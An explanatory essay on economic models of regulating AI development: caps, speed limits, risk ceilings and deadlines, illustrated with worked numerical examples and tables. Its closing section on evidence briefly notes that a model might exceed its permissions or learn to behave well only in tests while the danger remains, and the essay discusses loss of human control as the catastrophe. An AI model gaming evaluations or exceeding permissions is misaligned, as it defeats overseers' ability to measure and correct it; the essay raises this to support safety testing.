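In the 2024 model, a technology is either good or harmful, and at first nobody knows which. A developer raises the technology's level from zero. The level could be the computing power used to train the largest AI models, or how widely people use them. The developer can stop at any point but can't lower the level, since people who have learned to build something will always know how.

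The regulator and the developer start with the same belief about whether the technology is good. As the level of development rises, the developer may get evidence that the regulator never sees, whereas Acemoglu and Lensman assume that everyone learns the same things. The developer also prefers more development than the regulator does for any given belief, perhaps because it bears only part of the harm or takes a large share of the gains. The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid each level of development. It can't make taxes or subsidies depend on whether the technology turns out to be harmful, because that may become clear only much later.

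A small example shows the conflict. Let l be the level, and let p be the probability that the technology is good. A good technology is worth l to society and a harmful one costs society l². The developer gets the full benefit but bears half the harm. Expected utility from stopping at level l is then

regulator: p × l − (1 − p) × l²

developer: p × l − (1 − p) × l²/2.

The regulator's best level is p/(2(1 − p)), and the developer's is twice that. When the belief p is 80 percent, the regulator prefers level 2 and the developer prefers level 4. The regulator's expected utility is 0.8 at level 2 and zero at level 4.

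Private evidence makes the problem harder. At level 2, the regulator would want to continue only if the probability that the technology is good were above 80 percent, but the developer continues whenever it is above 67 percent. If a worrying test lowers the developer's belief from 80 to 70 percent, the developer will therefore carry on, and the regulator won't know about the test. Koh and Sanguanmoo use the term "weak optimism" for beliefs like this, which lead the developer to continue but would lead a regulator who shared them to stop.

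### Why a cap gives the best guarantee

Suppose the regulator forbids development beyond level 2 and sets no other limits. If the developer learns nothing, it develops to level 2, which is worth 0.8 to the regulator.

The developer's private learning can't make this worse for the regulator. The developer stops early, at level 1, only if its belief has fallen to 50 percent or less. At such a belief the regulator would have wanted to stop even sooner, so it is better off than if the developer had gone on to 2. If it doesn't stop early, the developer goes to 2, whatever it has learned. The regulator therefore does at least as well as if development always went to 2. Always going to 2 is worth 0.8 on average however much the developer learns, because the developer's possible later beliefs must average out at the original 80 percent.

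No other policy can guarantee more than 0.8, because the developer might learn nothing, and then even a regulator with full control of the technology could get no more than that.

The developer's private learning often helps the regulator. If the developer learns for certain at level 1 whether the technology is good, it stops there when the technology is harmful and continues to level 2 when it is good, which raises the regulator's expected utility to 1.4. A tax on each unit of development would interfere with this. A tax of 0.4 per unit would make an uninformed developer stop at level 2 on its own, but it would also stop a developer at level 1 that is 68 percent sure the technology is good, even though the regulator would want that developer to continue. With no tax below the cap, the developer never stops too soon.

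The 2024 paper adds a fixed fee that the developer pays before starting. The regulator sets the fee equal to the profit that an uninformed developer would expect. Learning can only raise expected profit, so the developer always agrees to pay, and afterwards the fee has no effect on when it stops. Because the regulator counts the revenue as a gain, it chooses the cap that maximises the two parties' combined utility. In the example, that raises the cap from 2 to 2.67, with a fee of 1.42. The higher cap makes sense if the regulator's benefit leaves out the developer's profit. Otherwise, the regulator is counting the same money twice, and the cap should stay at 2.

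The fee also works only if the developer knows no more than the regulator at the outset. A developer that already puts the probability at 70 percent expects a profit of at most 0.82 and would refuse to pay 1.42, even though a regulator with the same belief would want some development. This is a serious weakness in regulating AI, because companies already know a good deal that governments don't. The cap doesn't depend on the fee, which the 2026 paper drops.

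Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a cap with a fixed fee is still optimal in two harder cases. In one, the developer chooses what to investigate, and the regulator doesn't know how much the research costs. In the other, the regulator doesn't know the developer's payoffs and has to set a fee that even the least profitable developer it considers possible would pay.

### What goes wrong without a cap

Without a cap, the regulator's losses can grow without limit. In the worst case, the only news the developer can receive is proof that the technology is harmful. While no proof arrives, the developer grows more confident that the technology is safe, just fast enough to keep going.

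In the example's worst case, the developer learns nothing up to level 4, where an uninformed developer would stop. Beyond level 4, bad news may arrive at any moment if the technology is harmful, and the developer stops as soon as it does. The last column of the table gives the regulator's expected utility if technical limits end development at each level.

| Level | Developer's belief if no bad news has come | Belief at which the regulator would continue | Regulator's expected utility |
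|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80% | 89% | 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 95% | −4.8 |
| 20 | 95% | 98% | −12.8 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 99.5% | −76.8 |

Past level 4, the chance that the technology is harmful and nobody has noticed is 0.8/l, where l is the level. This chance falls as the level rises, but the harm from one more unit of development grows at the same rate, so the expected harm per unit stays constant. The developer counts this harm as 0.8, which equals the expected benefit, so it is indifferent between stopping and continuing, and it continues. The regulator counts twice as much harm, 1.6, and so expects a net loss of 0.8 on every unit. The developer does not look reckless, because its confidence is based on real evidence and it stops when it finds a problem.

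The tax of 0.4 per unit only slows the losses. It makes an uninformed developer stop at level 2, the regulator's preferred level. But if bad news of the same kind can arrive from level 2 onward, the developer continues past 2 as long as none arrives. Excluding tax revenue, the regulator's expected utility falls to 0.08 if development can reach level 10, and to about −13 if it can reach level 100.

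A higher tax would prevent this. In the example, a tax of 0.5 or more keeps the regulator's expected utility from ever falling below zero, whatever the developer learns. It also makes an uninformed developer stop at 1.5 or earlier, so the tax can guarantee at most 0.75, slightly less than the cap's 0.8. The cap's bigger advantage is that the regulator can set it without knowing how much of the harm the developer bears, whereas the tax threshold of 0.5 depends on the developer bearing half.

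Koh and Sanguanmoo's proof that losses can be unbounded covers only particular payoffs and assumes no tax. In one of their examples, both parties are risk-averse and the harm grows exponentially. The developer becomes confident quickly, but the regulator's losses grow faster if the regulator is more than twice as risk-averse as the developer. With a linear tax, the worst case follows the same pattern, but the developer needs more reassurance to continue. A tax that rises steeply enough with the level eventually stops the developer, and a cap is the extreme form of such a tax.

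The unbounded loss, like Weitzman's dismal theorem, depends on harm having no limit. The loss from extinction is bounded, so the case for a cap for extinction risks rests on the conflict of interest rather than an infinite loss.

Caps also do well when the regulator doesn't know whether the people who most want a harmful product are those whose use of it does the most harm to others. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, finds that a ceiling on quantity is then the best policy, judged by the worst case. If the regulator knows whether that harm rises or falls with demand, a uniform tax can be best.

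### A speed limit when waiting brings evidence

In the 2026 paper, both parties can learn by waiting as well as by developing. Utility now arrives in every period, the level can rise but never fall, and the regulator ignores revenue. The developer always knows at least as much as the regulator. The best guarantee comes from an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator works out the level it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information, and forbids the developer from exceeding that level. Below it, there is again no tax.

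Suppose the example lasts for two periods that count equally, and public evidence arrives between them. There is an 80 percent chance that the evidence raises the regulator's belief from 80 to 90 percent, and a 20 percent chance that it lowers the belief to 40 percent. The regulator should set the first cap at about 1.4 instead of 2, because anything it allows now will keep doing harm in the second period if the news is bad. The cap rises to 4.5 after good news, but after bad news it stays at 1.4 and development stops.

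The limit slows development only because the regulator expects to learn something. If no evidence were coming, the regulator would allow level 2 immediately and never change the cap. (*Technology Speed Limits* also describes a version in which harmful technologies can become safe over time, for instance through safety research, which gives the regulator another reason to go slowly.)

The proof is harder than in the 2024 model because the developer may now go slower than the limit to keep its options open. The key step shows that whenever the developer gains by going slower, the regulator gains too, because the regulator gives harm more weight relative to benefit than the developer does.

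Whether the regulator would stick to its limit depends on whether the limit is time-consistent. A policy is time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some replacement would do at least as well whatever the developer knows or wants, and better in some cases. Suppose the regulator instead charges the developer a fee of 1 at the start of the one-period example and refunds it at level 2. This also guarantees 0.8. But once the developer has paid, the regulator would rather cancel the refund, because it gives the developer a reason to continue after bad news. A developer who foresees this won't believe in the promised refund.

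A speed limit avoids the problem because at every date it equals what the regulator would choose at that point. *Technology Speed Limits* proves that it is the only time-consistent policy with the best guarantee, apart from payments that don't affect anyone's choices. The proof assumes a finite number of technology levels and a guarantee that holds whatever the developer wants and whatever it learns. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo 2025), a revision of the first paper, had already claimed uniqueness for a cap that moves with new information.

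Time consistency is useful for AI policy, since no government can bind itself for decades. But the result applies to a single regulator whose aims never change. It doesn't protect the limit from a new government that cares less about the harm, or from a company that persuades officials to raise their estimate of safety.

### The cap follows the regulator's own estimate

An expected-utility maximiser with a belief of 80 percent would also choose a cap of 2, so fear of the developer's private learning doesn't lower the cap. Under the other worst-case rules, caution could change how much AI the planner wanted. In these two papers, once revenue is set aside, robustness changes only the policy instrument. A regulator who distrusts the developer should replace a tax with a cap, but has no reason to set the cap below the level it would choose itself.

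The cap is stricter than the policy of a regulator who knows how the developer learns. If the regulator knew that the developer would discover the truth at level 1, and that development could go no further than level 10, it would impose no cap, and its expected utility would be 7.8 instead of 1.4. A regulator that uses the cap gives up this difference in exchange for the guarantee. It can't recover the difference by asking the developer what it has found, because a weakly optimistic developer would give the same answer as one with proof of safety. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no system of reports can improve the guarantee, though reports might still help in cases other than the worst one. In the abstract of the 2025 revision, they claim that the moving cap outperforms all other robust policies of a "regular" kind, whatever the developer learns.

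The invented problem has only two levels, stopping and proceeding. If the developer bears half of the loss from extinction, it proceeds whenever it believes δ is below 33 percent, whereas the planner's cutoff is 20 percent. A planner who accepts the experts' average of 12 percent allows it to proceed and has a guarantee of 1.10. If the developer then learns that the third expert is right and δ is 30 percent, it still proceeds. Learning which expert is right would raise the planner's value to 1.14, but the planner gets none of the extra 0.04 if only the developer learns it.

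All this assumes that the regulator has a probability, an assumption that the experts' dispute called into question. In the example with levels, suppose the three experts' estimates are of the chance that the technology is harmful.

| Chance that the technology is harmful | Regulator's cap |
|---|---|
| 1% (first expert) | 49.5 |
| 5% (second expert) | 9.5 |
| 12% (average) | 3.7 |
| 30% (third expert) | 1.2 |

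The highest cap is more than forty times the lowest, and the theorem doesn't help the regulator choose between them. A regulator who applied maxmin to the experts' estimates would set the cap at 1.2, so worst-case reasoning about the regulator's own beliefs does change the target. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge a tension in being Bayesian about what the regulator will learn while preparing for the worst about what the developer will learn.

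The regulator's estimate can also drift for poor reasons. *Technology Speed Limits* argues that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from scaling them up. A regulator may raise the cap because of such a record, but in the worst case a record without disasters also sustains weak optimism.

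### Rival developers and levels that are hard to measure

The models have a single developer. If harm depends on total development, a separate cap of 2 for each of two companies allows a total of 4, and the regulator's gain disappears. The regulator would have to divide one cap of 2 between them. If only the most advanced system matters, the same cap can apply to everyone, but private warnings lose much of their value. If one company gets bad news and stops at level 1, it prevents no harm if a rival that hasn't seen the news continues to 2. A company that knows this has less reason to stop. A national cap also doesn't apply to developers abroad.

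The cap also works only if the developer is less cautious than the regulator. In the example, a developer that receives a tenth of the benefits and bears half the harm would stop at 0.4, so the cap of 2 would have no effect and the regulator would need to offer a subsidy. This could happen with AI products when customers get most of the benefits and the company faces the lawsuits. It is much less likely with extinction, because a company's owners and staff would bear only a tiny fraction of the loss.

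Measurement may be the hardest practical problem. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that the level could be measured by the number of calculations used in training. Suppose the regulator caps this number, and better algorithms then double what a developer can achieve with the same number of calculations. The developer complies with a cap of 2 but reaches an effective level of 4, where the regulator's expected utility is zero. The regulator would have to lower the cap as algorithms improve, but the developer is likely to know about the improvements first.

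The regulator must also enforce the cap before anyone crosses it. In the model, the penalty for exceeding the cap is infinite, though any penalty large enough to deter the developer would work. Liability after the fact is a weak substitute, partly because nobody could collect payment after an extinction. It can also fail to deter when the payment is limited. Suppose the developer must pay for the half of the harm that it would otherwise escape, up to a maximum of 2. The developer's incentives then match the regulator's up to level 2, but an uninformed developer still goes to level 4 because the payment stops rising beyond level 2.

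Koh and Sanguanmoo liken their cap to a regulatory sandbox, in which companies try out new products under supervision without meeting all the usual rules. More than 50 jurisdictions had sandboxes for financial technology by 2020, and the EU's AI Act requires member states to set them up for AI. The comparison fits the freedom companies have under the cap better than it fits the cap itself, because a real sandbox usually covers particular products for a limited time, and companies can keep developing the underlying technology outside it. A sandbox alone also doesn't give a regulator enough information to adjust a cap sensibly. In advice on implementing the AI Act, the ADAPT Centre (2025), an Irish research centre, argues that a single sandbox can't address the wide range of uncertainties. It recommends running several schemes for learning about AI, including real-world tests and sharing information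 about serious incidents.

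## Promising a risk limit and a time limit when safety research may fail

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit caps how far developers may take a technology. Some proposals from 2026 would instead cap the risk and the length of the slowdown. Whether a government can keep to both limits depends on how much protection safety research provides, which nobody has measured. The economist Li Gan (not Joshua Gans, who modelled learning by use) treats this as the central unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a working paper dated November 2026.

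### The proposals to slow down

*How to pace the US frontier* (AI Futures Project, August 2026) lists four ways the United States could slow its leading AI companies. The government could pause improvements to the most capable models. It could make companies devote minimum shares of their computing power to certain uses, for example 70 percent to customers and 25 percent to published safety research. It could bar them from using models less than about nine months old in AI research. Or it could limit the risk each company creates, as judged by independent assessors, for example to a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. The group considers the risk limit the best option if assessors can judge the risk well, but admits that 1 percent is enormous. American aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

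Competition from China limits how long such a slowdown could last. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development stopped, because much Chinese progress comes from copying American models and methods.

Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, also called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slower gains in capability, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he describes current models as "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and says that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. Responding to a later essay by Amodei, Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years. Much of this dispute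 is about how productive safety research is.

### How the lab divides its compute

Gan models one AI lab as it moves between two of the AI Futures Project's milestones, from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Without regulation, this move takes 18 months. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, which is broader than extinction.

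The lab's compute (chips and the data centres that run them) doubles every six months. At full speed, the lab uses 45 percent of it to serve customers, 50 percent for research that makes models more capable and 5 percent for safety research. Better models speed up the research, so the lab covers the upper half of the capability range in the last three months.

Like Trammell and Aschenbrenner, Gan separates the danger of having a technology (state hazard) from the danger of developing it (step hazard). State hazard accumulates for as long as a model is in use, so slowing down increases it unless the lab learns something in the extra time. Total step hazard depends on how far the lab advances, not how quickly.

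What the lab learns goes into a stock of safety knowledge, S, which protects every later model:

hazard per month = (state hazard + step hazard × pace of advance) × e^(−S).

Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Each month S grows by

a × 0.086 × (0.5 + 0.5 × √(s / 0.05)),

where s is the share of compute spent on safety and a is the productivity of safety research. Gan sets a to 1 at the value that fits the AI Futures Project's judgments. At that value, a month of research at the usual 5 percent share removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard. Putting all compute into safety multiplies the share by 20 but speeds up learning only 2.74-fold.

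### Why 30 months may be too short

The regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed a ceiling and that no milestone will arrive more than 12 months late. The time limit applies to every milestone because a rival could overtake the lab at any stage. A promise is valid only if a single policy satisfies it at every value of productivity, a, that the regulator cannot rule out. Lower productivity always means more danger, so the regulator needs to check only the lowest of these values, which Gan calls the productivity bound.

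In the numerical example, the ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6 percent for each of three companies. Without any safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough to expect a catastrophe within about 11 days. The rest is arithmetic:

- The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times.
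- With all compute in safety research and a equal to 1, each halving takes 2.9 months. The lab therefore needs at least 17.2 months.
- The lab has 30 months, made up of the original 18 and the 12 that the deadline allows.
- Since 17.2/30 is about 0.57, the lab runs out of time if a is below 0.57.

At a productivity of 0.5, for instance, the research would take at least 34 months, however the work was arranged. Even 0.57 is optimistic, because a lab that spent all its compute on safety for 30 months would never build the final model.

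### Learning first, then repeating the original schedule

Gan's proposed policy, learn-then-replay, has two stages. For 12 months the lab stops advancing and puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows its original development schedule, with every milestone exactly a year late.

The lab's compute quadruples during the learning year, so the amount that was half of its total is now an eighth. In the second stage, the lab can match its original pace of development with that eighth and spend the other seven eighths on safety.

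This policy keeps both promises if a is at least 0.69. When a is 0.69, the lab builds up 1.96 units of safety knowledge in the first year and 2.78 in the next 18 months, or 4.74 in total. The earlier calculation required only 4.05, the natural logarithm of 57, because it left out step hazard. Advancing to the final model at full pace doubles the hazard, so the lab needs to halve it one more time. If the regulator can rule out values of a below 0.57 but not those between 0.57 and 0.69, it is unknown whether any policy can keep both promises.

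When productivity, a, is 0.69, learn-then-replay leaves an 8 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with about 88 percent at full speed under Gan's formulas. When a is 1, the probability is 2 percent with learn-then-replay and 75 percent at full speed. Comparing the 8 percent with the 75 percent therefore understates the benefit of learn-then-replay.

Under the policy, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years. They receive nothing for the first 30 months, and the five-year loss is small only because services become so valuable later. In the model, compute still doubles every six months, though a company with no customers for 30 months could hardly sustain that growth. If compute stayed constant during the learning year and then resumed its growth, the formulas imply that *a* would have to be at least 0.78.

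Stronger evidence about safety research would reduce the loss from the policy. A regulator who could rule out any productivity below 1 would need only 7.5 months of learning and could leave 39 percent of compute for customers afterwards. The five-year loss would fall to 4.1 percent, though customers would still lose about half the value of the first two years. This policy would leave an 8 percent risk when a is 1, because it has a smaller safety margin.

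### How much rests on the assumptions

The inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not estimates from data. The group offered its figures "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about how fast AI will develop and how hard alignment will be. It supposed that a full-speed transition has a 75 percent chance of ending in an AI takeover, and that good regulation could reduce this to 40 percent while the United States stayed ahead of China.

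Gan derives the productivity of safety research from the second judgment by assuming that the regulation is equivalent to a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research at its usual share and no growth in compute. The 0.57 is therefore a fraction of a figure that nobody measured. If the same pause reduced the risk only to 60 percent, a month of research would remove 3.6 percent of later hazard instead of 8.3 percent. With the ceiling unchanged, the lab would need at least 31.5 months of all-out safety research, and the two promises would conflict even at the fitted productivity.

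The table shows how other assumptions change the productivity that any policy would need and the productivity at which learn-then-replay is sure to work.

| Assumption changed | Any policy needs at least | Learn-then-replay needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed transition takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve | 0.22 | 0.64 |
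| Half of safety knowledge is lost as models improve | 0.49 | 1.07 |
| Deadline allows 6 months of delay | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Ceiling is ten times tighter | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Full-speed risk is 10 percent, same ceiling | 0.21 | 0.32 |
| Extra compute does not speed up safety research | 1.57 | 1.84 |

The first four rows are Gan's results, and the rest come from applying the same formulas to new inputs. Gan also tries full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, but lowers the ceiling in proportion each time, so the required productivity stays the same.

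In the bottom row, the most worrying case, people or ideas limit safety research rather than compute, so each halving takes eight months and the lab needs 47 months in all. Learn-then-replay would then leave a 40 percent risk at the fitted productivity, the figure Gan started from. The fall from 40 percent to 2 percent comes entirely from assuming that extra compute speeds up safety research, and the size of that speedup is only illustrative.

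The row for a tighter ceiling helps show where Lifland disagrees with Amodei. At the fitted productivity, a ceiling ten times tighter adds only about ten months of all-out safety research. Someone who expects to need many years must think that safety research is much less productive than in this example, or that extra compute helps it less.

### When to pause, and what a ceiling leaves open

Unlike Bostrom's models, which often favour a late pause, Gan's example favours starting a 12-month pause immediately and moving research compute into safety, which cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent. A late pause helps less because the current model is already dangerous by then, and little hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. Waiting is substantially better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also loses much of its value. If productivity triples and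 half the early knowledge is lost, starting after about nine months is best and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

A ceiling can also backfire if safety research is weak. The lab then has to slow down much more, and a lower hazard that lasts far longer can add up to more danger. Gan simulates a lab that slows just enough to obey the ceiling. At a quarter of the fitted productivity, it falls 52 months behind, and the probability of catastrophe rises from 75 to 95 percent. (This comparison adjusts the hazards to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent.)

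Rules that fix the shares of compute keep development on a known schedule but let the risk vary. If safety research achieves nothing, Gan's version of the minimum shares raises the risk by about 5 percentage points, because the lab spends longer at each level of capability.

Even a hazard ceiling that holds for the full 30 months does little to limit the total risk. A constant hazard of 0.0492 a month gives a 77 percent chance of catastrophe over that period. The 8 percent figure depends on following learn-then-replay, which keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time.

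### A guarantee compared with expected utility

Suppose a regulator thinks there is an 80 percent chance that a is 1 and a 20 percent chance that it is 0.5. No policy can guarantee both promises, because 0.5 is below 0.57. This would be true even if the chance of the lower value were 1 percent.

An expected-utility planner would weigh both cases. By Gan's formulas, learn-then-replay leaves a 2 percent risk if a is 1 and about 22 percent if it is 0.5, for a weighted average of 6 percent. With the invented problem's payoffs, and counting loss of control as extinction, the policy is worth 1.18 before any deduction for delay, so the planner prefers it to stopping, which is worth 1. A maxmin planner considers only the 22 percent risk, values the policy at 0.98 and stops.

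A regulator can use Gan's test to learn that it can't keep both promises, but not to decide which one to relax, because the model has no common unit for risk and lost services. A ceiling can also pass the test when an expected-utility planner would reject it. A permitted risk of 77 percent, for example, is far above the 20 percent cutoff in the invented problem.

A guarantee still has advantages over an average, because a legislature can write it into law without agreeing on probabilities for a, and outsiders can see when a deadline has passed. But the guarantee covers only one unknown. The regulator must still know the hazards, the growth of compute and the length of the lead over China, and the AI Futures Project's figures for these are no firmer than its figures for safety research.

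### What evidence could establish the lower bound

A regulator would need to know how much a month of safety research reduces the danger from later models. Existing risk assessments do not provide this. The AI Futures Project notes that a recent report by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, contains no quantitative estimates of risk.

Testers could begin with lesser failures, such as a model exceeding its permissions. They could count these failures in a fixed set of tests, apply a year of safety research to the same model and repeat the tests. If research reduced the failures at the rate Gan assumes for the hazard, they would fall to 36 percent of the first count when a is 1, and to 49 percent when a is 0.69. With about 200 failures in the first round, testers would have roughly an 80 percent chance of telling these two cases apart at the 5 percent significance level.

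So counting small failures is manageable, but it is much harder to show that fewer of them mean a proportionally smaller chance of losing control. A model might also learn to behave well only in tests, so that the failures disappeared while the danger remained.

The knowledge must also carry over to stronger models. Testers could check this by applying safety methods developed on older models to newer ones and measuring how much protection remains. If half the protection were lost over the transition, learn-then-replay would need a productivity above the fitted value. But these tests cover only existing models, and most of the hazard in Gan's example comes from models at the end of the transition.

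Companies hold most of the data needed to estimate how much protection safety research provides, and they would gain from a high estimate, since it permits a shorter pause and more paying customers. The AI Futures Project recommends trial requirements that 5 to 20 percent of compute go to safety research with published results. This would help, because outsiders could then check the estimate.

Evidence of this kind could plausibly show that safety research works on current models, but it could not yet establish a bound of 0.69 for models that nobody has built. Until it can, a government can promise to limit the hazard if it accepts a delay with no fixed end, or to limit the delay if it accepts an unknown risk.
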